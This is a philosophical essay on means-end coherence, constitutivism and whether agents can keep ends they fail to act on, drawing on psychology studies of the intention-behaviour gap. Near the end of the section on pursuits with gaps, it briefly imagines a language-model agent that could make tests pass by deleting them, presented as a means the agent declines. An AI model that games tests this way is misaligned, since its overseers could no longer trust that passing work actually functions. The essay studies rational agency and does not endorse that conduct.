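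Velleman faced this problem when he held that action aims at autonomy, or conscious control over one's behaviour. Philip Clark objected that such control is also what makes behaviour an action, so every action would achieve its aim. Velleman then changed his view. Bachman (2018), in *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*, draws a comparison with activities like walking. Someone who puts one foot in front of the other at a measured pace has succeeded at walking, and someone who doesn't is doing something else rather than walking badly.

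Bachman accepts this result for the means-end norm. His example is someone who intends to drink a cup of coffee but pours it down his shirt instead. Raising his arm, gripping the mug and lifting it are all actions that comply with the norm. He never drinks, so there is no action of drinking that breaks it. On this view, someone who breaks the norm fails to perform a single action but is still an agent. The norm still applies to him because, by intending to drink, he committed himself to doing what drinking takes.

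This is a good answer to the worry about agents, but it does not capture what is wrong with Mara. The man with the coffee chose the right movements and fumbled, whereas Mara has not chosen to look. If her only fault is that nothing was filed, she has done no worse than the woman who searches all evening for a form that is locked in an office across town.

Korsgaard answers that a bad action is a poor attempt to unify oneself. Like Plato, she compares souls to badly governed cities, and thinks a person can be ruled by honour, prudence, whatever appetite comes along or a single obsession. Pauer-Studer objects that people often plan bad actions carefully and carry them out wholeheartedly, so they may be as unified as anyone. G. A. Cohen's example is an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and can resist his impulses as well as the rest of us. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective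 Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard's account leaves no adequate room for evil. These objections don't affect modest constitutivists, who don't claim that the Mafioso is defective as an agent. He does better than Mara by the only norm in question if he collects his debts and keeps his alibis consistent.

Pauer-Studer's own solution is to distinguish constitutive rules, which make up a practice, from regulative rules, which guide its participants. One rule can be both. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and they carry on. If she keeps doing it, her opponent will eventually tell her that she has obviously given up playing. Pauer-Studer applies this distinction to Kant's categorical imperative. A person who acts on a principle that fails Kant's tests, for example by using someone merely as a means, breaks a regulative rule but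 is still a moral agent. A person who altogether rejects the idea of living under laws that everyone could share may lose her identity as a moral agent, though she is still an agent.

This improves on the simple chess comparison, in which anyone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing. One illegal move rarely ends a game. Mara's failure that evening looks like a similar lapse by someone who normally follows the rule, and to that extent Pauer-Studer's reply applies to taking the means as well as to morality.

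Pauer-Studer's distinction carries over less well when we ask what accepting the rule involves. People can reject morality by thinking about it and deciding against it, but someone who decides that there is no means-end norm still puts the kettle on when she wants tea. Nor would endorsing the norm have moved Otto. "Accepting" the constitutive rule must therefore consist in being ready to take means, whatever the person thinks about the norm. The distinction then becomes one between having this readiness and using it on a particular occasion. This is useful, but it comes from the idea of a disposition and depends little on the idea of two kinds of rule.

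Pauer-Studer's reply can allow for agents who break the means-end norm, but not for agents who have no part in it. A basketball player who is sent off is still a person. Similarly, Pauer-Studer treats the moral law as constitutive of moral agency and not of agency as such, so she can say that someone who rejects morality is still an agent. But someone who lost all readiness to take means would have no wider practice of pursuing ends to remain in. The modest constitutivist can accept this limit, because it is hard to see what such an agent would be like.

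It is harder to say how often a person can break the norm and still count as an agent. In chess, the opponent decides when a player has moved pawns sideways too often to count as playing, and in basketball a referee decides, but nobody decides this for agents.

### How high to set the minimum

Lindeman uses the term "Threshold Commitment" for the view that members of a kind must meet the kind's norms at least partly. The difficulty is where to put the threshold. If it is low, so that an agent only has to take the means she believes necessary once in a while, then Mara and nearly everybody else are agents. But the claim that agency requires coherence is then weak. It gives Mara no reason to get off the sofa, because she already takes such means often enough to count as an agent. Clark objected similarly to a variant of Velleman's view, arguing that autonomy up to some threshold could not be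 the standard by which we assess actions. Katsafanas allows that a builder must aim at a good house only in the sense of one good enough to be a house, and a builder who accepts this can ask why he should do any more.

If the minimum is instead high, the view has implausible results. Suppose an agent must take the necessary means at least 85 per cent of the time. Mara has filed nine of her ten returns, or 90 per cent. If she misses next year's, she will have filed nine of eleven, or about 82 per cent, and will no longer be an agent. Many people who put off forms and dental appointments would already have lost their agency.

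Lindeman argues that thresholds also weaken the norm, a problem she calls "normative anemia". If someone exactly at the minimum fails once more, she stops being an agent rather than becoming a worse one, and the norm applies only to agents. Nobody could then criticise her, as an agent, for the failure that matters most.

Her other objections start from kinds that seem to have no such minimum. There are good and bad spouses, but people become spouses through something like a wedding and stop being spouses through divorce or death, however good or bad they are at it. Lindeman also imagines a very bad house that is about to collapse. Just as one more defect takes it below the supposed minimum, a passing witch raises a wind that holds it up. The wind doesn't make it a better house, but it would be odd to deny that it is still a house. Lindeman thinks Korsgaard's crumbling house seemed convincing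 only because cracks often *cause* a collapse, when only the collapse itself ends the house.

Coleman (2023), in *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds*, answers the objection about spouses. She thinks Lindeman conflates being a spouse, a legal status with no standards of its own, with being a life partner, which does have standards. Someone who neglects those standards badly enough stops being a life partner. If a worthwhile social kind has standards but no minimum, we could give it one. Coleman imagines a country that sells medical licences to anyone who pays the fee and lets doctors keep them however little they help their patients. The right response would be to change the licensing. This is convincing about doctors, but nobody licenses agents, and we cannot settle whether Mara has ends by agreeing on a minimum standard.

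Lindeman's own proposal drops the requirement of minimally good performance. A diseased heart may be unable to pump blood, and a water pump may pump blood well without being a heart. Ruth Millikan explains this by saying that a thing is a heart because of its history, not its powers. Houses also have histories, because builders chose their form to shelter people. Lindeman suggests that constitutivists could explain other norm-governed kinds in this way, though she does not work out the details for agents. On such an account, agency would not come in degrees, although agents could perform better or worse. The right kind of history would make a thing answerable to the norm, even if it neither met the norm nor tended to.

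Mara is an easy case for this proposal. She is working badly tonight, but she is still an agent, just as a weak heart is still a heart. Otto is harder. If he has the same sort of history as other people, he could be an agent who never takes a means to anything, just as a heart that never beat is still a heart. But the regress argument gave us reason to doubt that Otto has ends at all, and an agent without ends is not what the modest constitutivist set out to explain. The proposal also implies that a being with the wrong history would not be an agent, however well it pursued its goals.

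### Putting the minimum in the readiness

A better reply to the threshold problem keeps Lindeman's diagnosis of the house but drops her appeal to history. A cracked house is still a house until it collapses. Likewise, someone who fails to take a means is still an agent unless she loses the readiness to take means. The minimum for agency is then that Mara tend to take the means she believes necessary, whereas the norm requires her to intend them every time or give up the end.

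This separation makes a low minimum much less of a problem. Someone who only just qualifies as an agent is still subject to the whole norm, as Katsafanas's shack is subject to the same standards as the stone house. The norm also still applies to her when she breaks it, because a single failure may be a sign that she has lost the readiness, but it isn't itself that loss. The reply still needs something like Valaris's claim that acting is for getting things done, or Fix's account of capacities, to explain why anyone should criticise Mara for a lapse.

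Lindeman borrows a distinction from Barbara Vetter that helps show how strong the readiness to take means has to be. A thing is breakable if there is even one condition in which it would break, but it is fragile only if it would break in sufficiently many. If readiness were like being breakable, it would be too easy to have, because there might be some emergency in which even the most inert person would move. It has to be more like being fragile. That makes the minimum vague, but wine glasses are fragile even though nobody can say exactly how easily a glass has to break to be fragile.

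Possible cases count as well as actual ones. Mara's readiness depends on what she would do if she were less tired, if the form were on the table or if the penalty were larger. Her record of nine returns out of ten is evidence of her readiness but doesn't constitute it, so a second missed return would not in itself make her less ready. A person with a terrible record might also have the readiness, if she had spent years in circumstances that happened to keep her from acting on it.

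The same test works for a single end. Suppose Mara tends to take the means to most of her ends, but nothing would get her to take a step towards filing, not even a flatmate dropping the form into her lap. Then it is natural to say that filing is not one of her ends, whatever she tells her sister. If she would fill in the form as soon as her flatmate gave it to her, she has some readiness that concerns filing in particular. So the graded view can hold that every pursuit contains some coherence of its own, though that coherence may not show on the night in question.

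This view is weaker than the claim that agents take the means to their ends, but it still implies that nothing can have an end while being disposed to do nothing about it in nearly all circumstances.

### Four classes of agent

We can now sort cases by whether something has the readiness to take the means to its ends, and whether it intends, in the conduct we are considering, the means it believes necessary.

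- A *full agent* has the readiness and meets the norm. Mara's sister also has a return to file tonight and is missing the same form. She turns out the drawers, finds it and files. "Full" does not mean flawless over a lifetime, and next year she may be the one on the sofa.
- A *defective agent* clearly has the readiness but falls short of the norm. This is Mara, if she still intends to file.
- A *marginal agent* is so close to the minimum that it is unclear whether the readiness is there. Imagine a baby who sometimes pulls a blanket towards her when there is a toy on it. She does it slightly more often than when the toy is beside the blanket, and she often loses interest halfway. She may be taking a means to getting the toy, or she may just like pulling blankets.
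- A *non-agent* has no such readiness. Otto belongs here if no desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, ever moves him or ever would.

An agent does not stop being one because a single stretch of its behaviour is not an action. Thompson, in *Body as unity of action*, explains Korsgaard's view with the example of a giraffe that accidentally falls off a cliff. The giraffe does nothing in falling, so the fall is not a defective action. But it was acting a moment earlier, when it stretched up to eat the leaves of a tall tree.

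A defective agent does not become a marginal one, however badly she fails. Even if Mara spent the worst evening of her life beside six unopened letters from the tax office, she would be no closer to the baby's position, because we doubt whether the baby takes means to ends at all. An agent's class also depends on which ends we consider, so Mara may be a full agent at work and a defective one at home.

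Philosophers who reject this way of setting the minimum would classify some of the cases differently. Korsgaard might prefer a continuous scale of agency to the line between Mara and her sister. On Lindeman's proposal, Otto could be a defective agent if he had the right history. Defenders of the strict view would say that Mara has one end fewer, rather than that she is a defective agent. On the graded view she still has the end, but how she is classified depends on what she would do in circumstances that have not come up, and nobody can observe that by watching her, or a machine, fail once.

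## Rival views that make coherence a basis for attributing ends, or no requirement at all

Interpretationists think that fitting a pattern of this kind is all there is to having an end. On their view, a system has beliefs and ends if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is largely rational and attributing them to it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known philosophers to hold versions of this view. Interpretationists agree with constitutivists that anything with ends must be mostly coherent, but they need not claim that anyone is required to be coherent.

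### Ends as a way of predicting behaviour

Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Its opponent cannot work out its moves from its circuits, but she can predict many of them by supposing that it wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a sensible move. Davidson argued that someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language can begin to assign meanings to his words only by supposing that his beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together.

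The best argument for interpretationism is that attributing an end to someone is useless unless we assume that he tends to do what he thinks will achieve it. Suppose we say that Otto wants to be warmer, but do not assume that he tends to do what he thinks will warm him. He might shut the window, open it wider or hum, and we have no reason to expect any of these more than the others. We could just as well have said that he wants to be colder. If he never takes any means to anything, attributing ends to him predicts nothing, so he has no ends.

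Mara is different because her one failure leaves most of the pattern in place. If we suppose that she intends to file, we correctly predict that she will refuse her sister's call and fill in the form once it is in front of her, but wrongly predict that she will get up to look for it. One wrong prediction among many right ones is no reason to drop the attribution, so an interpretationist can say that she has the end and is failing to take the means to it.

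The graded view implies the same about Mara and Otto, at least if the minimum for agency is a readiness to take means. But interpretationists use coherence to decide whether someone has an end at all, and nothing follows from this about what anyone ought to do. Similarly, meteorologists identify a monsoon by a seasonal pattern of wind and rain. A dry week in July is compatible with a monsoon, and it doesn't mean the monsoon has done anything wrong. Interpretationists could add that people are answerable to the standards we use to interpret them, and Davidson seems to have believed something like this. Without that further claim, they can treat Mara's evening only as a case where our predictions fail.

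Interpretationists also have to choose between attributions. Perhaps Mara intends to file *unless it takes more than five minutes' effort*. This predicts everything she does tonight, including staying on the sofa, and makes her coherent. If we always prefer the interpretation on which a person is most rational, we will never find anyone incoherent, and we will end up with the strict view. An interpretationist can reply that "she intends to file" is simpler and fits better with the nine returns she did file, some of which presumably took more than five minutes. That seems right, but no rule settles how much weight to give simplicity, and in a closer case two reasonable interpreters could disagree about whether someone had been incoherent.

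### Looking inside the system

Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* compares two approaches to AI agency. Behaviour-based accounts, many of them inspired by Dennett, count a system as an agent if it shows the right pattern of bringing about outcomes. This would make it easier to establish that a machine has ends, since its inner workings are often hard to understand. Realist accounts require the system to have internal states that really represent goals and to use them in calculating what to do.

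Shea points out that only the behaviour-based accounts guarantee some coherence. A system whose outputs kept undoing one another would not show a pattern of bringing anything about, but it could still contain perfectly good representations of two goals with nothing to make them work together. Shea claims that realists should add a coherence requirement, because agents characteristically have mechanisms for producing coherence and do display some of it. He does not argue that either approach is correct.

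One of Shea's examples is a person at a buffet who wants food and also wants her friends to think well of her. She has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If she prioritises one now and the other a minute later, she may achieve neither, even if she is good at working out the best means to each. Shea thinks this danger grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, and he notes that substantial incoherence is normal in human beings. His position resembles the graded view because he treats coherence mechanisms as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent, but he does not say that a less coherent system has broken a norm.

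Coherence in Shea's loose sense covers more than taking the means to one's ends. A software agent might delete old logs to save disk space, restore them an hour later to have complete records, then delete them again. It may be means-end coherent at every moment, since each action serves the goal it has at that time, but it has no settled way of trading off the two goals.

The choice between the two approaches affects what we could find out about agents. On a behaviour-based account, we cannot *discover* that things with ends are mostly coherent, because we used their coherence to decide that they had ends. On a realist account, we might look inside a system, find that it represents a goal, and then find that it does very little about it. But a realist must also explain why the internal state is an end and not just a record of one, since a shopping list also represents goals and nobody thinks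 it has them. If the realist answers that a real end tends to make the system take the means to it, the account relies on the same readiness as the graded view, now treated as a fact about the system's machinery. So neither method is enough by itself, because the same behaviour is compatible with too many attributions of ends, and an internal representation counts as an end only because of what it tends to do.

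### Coherence as a norm of planning

Michael Bratman, by contrast, thinks there is a norm of means-end coherence, and that it applies to intentions because of what planning does for us. People have little time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their future selves, so they settle some matters in advance and leave the details for later. Mara might decide on Monday to file on Thursday evening, keep Thursday free, and put off thinking about which forms she needs. Plans like this are useful only if people fill them in. Keeping Thursday free doesn't help Mara if she never adds the steps that filing requires.

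On this view, Mara does intend to file, and she breaks a norm by not intending to look. But the norm applies only to agents that plan. A cat stalking a bird is pursuing an end, though it presumably doesn't plan days ahead. Bratman can therefore fault Mara without claiming that anything with ends must be coherent.

A critic can object, as Kolodny and Shaver did to Korsgaard, that the usefulness of planning gives Mara a reason to be *generally* disposed to fill in her plans, but no reason to do so tonight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's answer is that we have a reason to govern ourselves and that means-end coherence is part of self-governance, so each instance of incoherence is a way of failing to govern oneself. This resembles constitutivism, except that coherence is part of self-governance, which an agent can lack. Bratman's answer also depends on our having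 a reason to govern ourselves, and Mara could ask why she has to do so tonight.

Jonathan Way offers a more practical reason. An intention uses up attention, because the person keeps track of her progress and stays ready to act. If Mara is never going to look for the form, that attention is wasted, and she would do better to drop the intention and watch a film. This explains why her combination of attitudes is bad to have, but perhaps not why it strikes us as irrational and not just wasteful.

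### Why consistent beliefs are not enough

Some philosophers, whom others call cognitivists, think that the norm Bratman defends is really a norm about belief. They start from the idea that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. In Mara's case, the argument goes like this:

1. Mara intends to file, so she believes that she will file.
2. She believes that she will file only if she intends to look for the form.
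3. These two beliefs imply that she intends to look. So she is required either to believe that she intends to look or to give up one of the other two beliefs.

She is no longer incoherent if she gives up either the belief that she will file or the belief that filing requires a search. On this theory, giving up the first belief also means giving up the intention. Cognitivists conclude that the only thing wrong with her was that her beliefs were incoherent.

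Mara's remaining way out is to believe that she intends to look. Bratman objects that this belief could be false, as when a procrastinator wrongly believes that she is about to get up. Mara's beliefs would then be coherent with one another, but she still would not intend to look, so she would be as means-end incoherent as before.

Cognitivists could reply that nobody can be wrong about what she intends, but people make mistakes about their other attitudes, and it is hard to see why intentions should be an exception. Or they could say that false beliefs about one's own intentions are possible but irrational, a view Kieran Setiya has tried to defend. But a false belief is not usually incoherent, so he has to explain why this one is.

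Bratman also doubts the first step. He imagines a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is riding. The cyclist may well not believe that he will stop. Yet he would be incoherent if he thought that stopping required a left turn at the lights, knew that he had to decide on the turn now, and did not intend to make it. The cognitivist cannot explain this incoherence, because the explanation depends on the cyclist believing that he will stop.

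Wallace's version of the theory is weaker and avoids this example. He holds only that a person who intends to do something believes it is *possible* that she will. Suppose Mara knows that she does not intend to look, and believes that she cannot file unless she does intend to. She is then committed to believing that filing is impossible, which contradicts the belief that comes with her intention to file. But this explanation works only if she notices that she does not intend to look, and she might not. Bratman adds that a belief in mere possibility is too weak to explain a related norm. It is irrational to intend to go to a match and also intend not to go, but it is consistent to believe that one may go and that one may not.

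The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a further problem for a version on which intending to file only rules out believing that one will not. Mara has excellent evidence that she does not intend to look for the form. If she were simply putting her beliefs in order, she ought to conclude that she will not file, which would mean giving up the end. The means-end norm also allows her to keep the end and look for the form, but her evidence does not support that response.

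Bratman's argument seems to me to succeed against the simple form of cognitivism. The more complicated forms need extra assumptions about self-knowledge that are about as controversial as the norm they are supposed to explain. If Bratman is right, an experiment that measures how well a model's belief-like states fit together does not by itself measure whether the model takes the means to its ends.

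### Doubts about whether incoherence is a fault

Bratman and the constitutivists both think that Mara goes wrong by being incoherent. Sceptics about this claim deny different things. Raz and Niko Kolodny accept that people can be means-end incoherent, but doubt that they go wrong simply by being so. Finlay denies that people can be means-end incoherent at all. A convincing case of someone who kept an end while knowingly not intending the necessary means would refute Finlay. It would not refute Raz and Kolodny, because no number of such cases would show that the people in them were at fault.

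Raz thinks that people's reasons for taking means come from the value of what the means lead to, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would be very odd to say that she has no reason to buy food. By contrast, adopting the goal of killing someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to buy poison. Raz's *facilitative principle* is that anyone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to carry out one, but only one, of the available plans that would make it possible.

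If Mara has good reason to file, she has a reason to look for the form, whether or not she intends to file. Raz argues that failing to take the means to one's ends is not a distinctive kind of failure, which is why he calls instrumental rationality a myth. In his example, a teacher shows weakness if she cares about her work but does not write comments on essays. He says a teacher also shows weakness if she believes she ought to care about her work but does not. The fault is the same in both cases but occurs at a different stage.

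Raz still allows that incoherent agents can be criticized. Wallace (2005) explains in *Comment on Raz* that Raz also believes in virtues of agency, which are dispositions and habits of thought that generally help us achieve what we set out to do. Mara's incoherence is then a sign that she is not functioning well, much as misreading a road sign in good light would be a sign of poor eyesight. It does not follow that she has a reason to function well on every occasion. For example, a man who cannot rid himself of the intention to kill his boss has no reason to be efficient about it.

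In the terms of the last section, Raz's Mara looks like a defective agent. A constitutivist could accept most of this and dispute only whether the standard of good functioning comes from agency itself. The more serious disagreement is about the standard's role. When Mara notices that she intends to file but is not looking for the form, it seems to her that she has to do something about it, and the judgment that she is functioning badly does not obviously explain why.

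Raz also argues that incoherence is possible. He says that a person who fails to pursue the means has not necessarily lost the end, because she may feel conflict, guilt or remorse about the failure. Finlay replies that people have these feelings about things they merely want, or think they ought to have intended. Finlay is right about this, since Mara could feel dreadful at ten to midnight whether she still intends to file or gave up at nine o'clock. Her refusal to take her sister's call is better evidence that she still intends to file.

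### What Kolodny puts in place of the norm

Kolodny asks what reason there could be to be coherent as such. Reasons for believing something are usually evidence that it is true, and reasons for intending something are usually about what is worth doing. A reason for coherence would have to apply to a belief and two intentions at once, and it is unclear what consideration could do that.

He suggests that incoherence may only be a symptom of a mistaken attitude. Perhaps whenever Mara is incoherent, she ought not to intend to file, ought not to believe that she needs the form, or ought to intend to look. A separate norm against the combination would then be unnecessary. But sometimes no single attitude is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shopper who needs a can of beans and has two equally good cans in front of her. Suppose she intends to take the left one and knows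 that this requires reaching to the left, but does not intend to reach. Her intention is permissible and her belief is correct, but it was never true that she ought to reach left, since she could just as well take the other can. One could reply that she gave herself a tie-breaking reason by settling on the left can, but this is controversial and hard to reconcile with Raz's point about the murderer.

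Kolodny also explains why coherence *seems* to be required, in what is called the Transparency Account. When Mara's sister calls her irrational, the sister is pointing out what Mara already thinks she has reason to do. If Mara thinks she ought to look for the form, the criticism will feel compelling to her. But she might be mistaken about her reasons, so the requirement is only apparent.

This describes many ordinary criticisms well, but it does not cover the woman who knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss and instead decides to poison the coffee. Her decision goes against her own judgment, but it also ends her incoherence, and in that respect she seems to have put something right. Critics have attacked the account in other ways. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* rejects it and sketches a proposal on which rationality has a genuine normative role. *Vindicating the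 normativity of rationality* rejects the demand for an independent reason to be rational, which it compares to the demand for an independent reason to be moral. On that approach, a philosopher ought to explain what rational requirements are in a way that shows why they are normative by nature. Constitutivists try to do this, but they cannot assume they have succeeded.

Most of these doubts apply to coherence of every kind, including coherence among beliefs. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of the wider doubts raised by Kolodny and Broome, and that this is why few philosophers now see any special problem about means and ends, though Sylvan does. Someone who respects her flatmate's privacy, and so decides to knock before entering, need not think of knocking as a way of bringing about a state of affairs in which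 she has respected his privacy, because knocking is just what respect amounts to when the door is shut. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is like this, and that we can do without instrumental rationality while keeping other standards for how intentions should fit together. The argument is persuasive about knocking but less so about Mara, who does not search the drawers for the sake of anything that searching expresses in the way that knocking expresses respect.

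### An appearance that comes from desire

The discussion of the strict view covered Finlay's reasons for denying that incoherence is possible, which depend on his two tests for a command of reason. He still has to explain why people talk as if there were a norm. He thinks that when people say "ought", they always presuppose some end and recommend an action as serving it. A friend who says, "If you want to read a defence of Kant, you should read Korsgaard", is passing on information about books, not reporting a demand of reason.

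Finlay explains accusations of irrationality by the difference between lasting desires and passing ones. A footballer who loses his temper, commits a foul and costs his team the match has acted against what he steadily wants. When we call him irrational, we take the point of view of his steadier desires. We can do this even if we support the other team, which is why the criticism does not seem to depend on what *we* want. He would treat Mara in the same way. Her sister speaks up for her steady desire to get her return in, against her passing desire to stay where she is, although Mara no longer intends to file.

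This account of criticism does not depend on Finlay's claim that incoherence is impossible. Someone could agree that the sister is appealing to Mara's steadier desires and still think that Mara has the end. Finlay also says that we never need to tell people to take means they know are necessary, though we may need to remind them, or prod them when they lack resolve. The concession about prodding is awkward for him, because a person who knows what she has to do and needs prodding to do it looks rather like Mara. He would have to say that the prod, like the form dropped in Mara's lap, restores an intention she had lost.

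### Pursuits with gaps in them

On all of these views, the question is whether Mara's attitudes fit together at a moment. Tenenbaum thinks this is the wrong question. On his *extended theory of instrumental rationality*, the norm governs intentional actions that take time, such as writing a book, and the pursuit of the end, rather than an intention to achieve it, sets the standard. He holds that anyone pursuing an end has to pursue at least one *sufficient means*, a course that would be enough to achieve it, and that she is irrational if she knows she is not doing so.

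Long actions usually have gaps. Tenenbaum describes someone baking a cake who turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips some eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking on the cat does nothing for the cake, but she is still baking while she does it. Mara's first half-hour on the sofa might be a gap of this kind. If so, her failure may belong to the whole evening, during which she was filing her return but never did enough to get it filed, rather than to any one moment.

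Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, objects first that the theory overlooks people who have not yet begun to act. Suppose a man has decided to swim in a race tomorrow. He has long known that he must register, and online registration is about to close, but he does not intend to register. He seems plainly irrational, but he is not pursuing anything yet. Tenenbaum could answer that an action can start with a gap, so that someone who has decided to paint a fence has in a sense already begun. Brunero replies that if the swimmer never does anything towards the race, there are no other steps for the gap to lie between, and so no extended action. He compares the gap to the hole in a doughnut that somebody has eaten. He suggests letting intentions about the future set the standard alongside actions. This seems sensible, and the theory also needs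 this change to cover Mara if she never opened the tax website.

His other criticism is that people can rationally refuse a sufficient means. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmail would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead she lobbies the committee and writes a detailed request, unsure whether this will be enough. She does not take the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she is not irrational. Tenenbaum replies to such cases that her end has become *trying* to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that.

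Brunero thinks this misdescribes Patty, whose end is to get a logician hired, not just to try. If she succeeds, we will naturally say that she was getting a logician hired all along. The reply also removes conflicts between ends. If a hire would automatically put her on the hiring committee, she cannot both get one and stay off the committee, but she can *try* to get one and stay off it. The most serious problem is that the reply excuses irrational refusals too. Suppose instead that the mathematics department has offered Patty a post and she only has to collect the paperwork from its building, but she has a phobia of the building and goes on lobbying. She is being irrational, yet she is just as unwilling to take the sure means as the Patty who refuses on principle. The difference is that only the principled Patty has a good reason for refusing, and Tenenbaum's principles do not mention such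 reasons.

These details matter for any agent that pursues an end over many steps, such as a language-model agent that spends two hours repairing a piece of software. Reading an irrelevant file at the fortieth step may be no worse than checking on the cat. If the agent could make every test pass by deleting the tests but works on the code instead, it has refused a means that might seem sufficient, as the principled Patty did. If it announces a plan and stops there, its behaviour shows no pursuit that it could have failed at, though it may still have failed to do what it intended. To judge the agent, we have to look at the whole run rather than any single step, and we need some idea of how long a gap can last before the agent is no longer pursuing the end.

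## Whether people keep ends they fail to act on

Finlay holds that nobody can keep an end while knowingly not intending a means they believe necessary. Raz and Bratman think people do this, and on the graded view it is an ordinary way of being a defective agent. Part of this disagreement is empirical, so psychology ought to help. Psychologists have recorded whether tens of thousands of people did what they said they would do, but they have rarely asked whether those who didn't still had the end and knew they weren't intending a means they believed necessary. To settle the disagreement, a study would have to show that someone met all four conditions for means-end incoherence at the same moment.

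### People who intend to act and don't

In the usual study, researchers ask people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise next week, and later check whether they did it. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran pooled 422 of these studies. According to Prestwich (2015), they had 82,107 participants, and people's intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in their behaviour, which psychologists regard as a large effect. The link looks weaker for exercise. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies, or about 17 per cent of the variance.

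These percentages don't measure how often intentions fail, because the link between intention and behaviour also weakens when people exercise without having intended to. The choice of method therefore matters. *Beyond the cross‐section* (2025) identifies two main approaches to the intention-behaviour gap. One measures explained variance, and the other sorts people by what they intended and what they did. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) report that when researchers sort people this way, most of the mismatch comes from "inclined abstainers", who intended to change their behaviour and didn't. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time.

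Intentions and behaviour could also be correlated without intentions causing behaviour. Regular runners, for example, may both intend to run and run because running is a habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ, and raised the behaviour by 0.36. So strengthening an intention does get people to do more, though the effect is modest. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show what share of the strengthened intentions failed.

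None of this is yet evidence of means-end incoherence. Sheeran and Webb distinguish goal intentions, such as intending to finish a paper, from behavioural intentions, such as intending to spend Monday morning working on it. A goal intention is what philosophers call an end, and a behavioural intention usually concerns a means to one, so means-end incoherence is a mismatch between the two. But most research on the gap studies whether people carry out their behavioural intentions, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) is also mainly concerned with behavioural intentions. Someone who decided to run on Tuesday and then stayed in did intend the means, as Mara does when she decides to look for the form and then falls asleep in the chair.

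A typical study shows that a person had an intention at one time and didn't act on it later. Researchers have to assume that she still had it when the time came to act. They rarely ask what she thought the action was necessary for, or whether she thought this was her last chance.

People sometimes fail to act on their ends for reasons that have little to do with incoherence. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after only five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they also had to attend to something else. Students underestimate how long their coursework will take, which is a mistaken belief about means. Other people miss an opportunity because they cannot decide between several ways to reach a goal.

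Sheeran and Webb's discussion of preparatory steps comes closer. People who strongly intend to use a condom may not get one beforehand or talk to their partner about it. Presumably they know they can't use a condom unless somebody has one. So this research is good evidence that they have an end and fairly good evidence that they know what it requires. It is weaker evidence about when they think they must act, because someone who hasn't bought condoms by Friday afternoon may think he can still buy some on the way out, or that his partner will bring some.

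### Plans that don't touch the end

Psychologists have also tried to close the gap by getting people to plan. An *implementation intention* is an if-then plan that specifies when, where and how a person will act. Mara might decide, "If the ten o'clock news finishes, then I will search the top drawer." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals. The tests involved over 8,000 people, and this effect came on top of any effect of having the goal (Gollwitzer and Oettingen 2011).

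Later work has reduced the estimate. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published a much larger meta-analysis, with 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, they found an average effect of 0.27 for behaviour and 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings. One method of correcting for bias in the published research lowered the overall figure to 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.22). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 puts the average planner ahead of about 61 per cent of people without plans, compared with 50 per cent if planning made no difference. So plans probably help, but most people who fail without one would probably fail with one too.

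Even a small effect is interesting here, because an if-then plan gives no reason to value the end. When researchers assign people at random to make a plan or not, the two groups start out caring about the end equally on average. Yet choosing a time and place in advance helps some people who would otherwise have failed to act. It should not help them if such people fail only because they never really had the end. They seem to have been ready to act and to have needed only a suitable cue, as we would expect if having an end involves a disposition that can fail to take effect.

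Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found that planning had larger effects among people who were already highly motivated to pursue the goal, which suggests that plans mostly help people act on ends they already have. The studies don't rule out that planning also strengthens the end, since people who have worked out when they will exercise may start to take exercising more seriously.

Defenders of the strict view have a better reply. Perhaps everyone has the end on Monday, but the people without a plan lose it on Thursday evening, when they would rather stay on the sofa. The people with a plan keep the end because they start acting before they have had time to reconsider. On this account, a plan protects the end from later changes of mind without altering it.

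Psychological research on how plans work is compatible with this reply, and it also suggests that many of the failures were not incoherent. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) explain that the situation named in a plan becomes easier to recall, so people notice it quickly when it arises. Sheeran and Webb add that the plan strongly links the situation to the response, which makes the response partly automatic. If a plan helps someone because it makes her notice her opportunity, then without the plan she may just have missed it. Mara can see the clock, so she doesn't need help with noticing. The experiments in which plans helped people overcome procrastination are more relevant to her.

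These experiments are good evidence that people had the end when the study began, and that the planners intended a particular means. They don't establish that the other participants lacked such an intention, since some of them must have made plans of their own. They also don't usually show that anyone thought the means were necessary, since a person who wants to exercise more could do so on Tuesday or Wednesday.

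### Paying for a gym and staying at home

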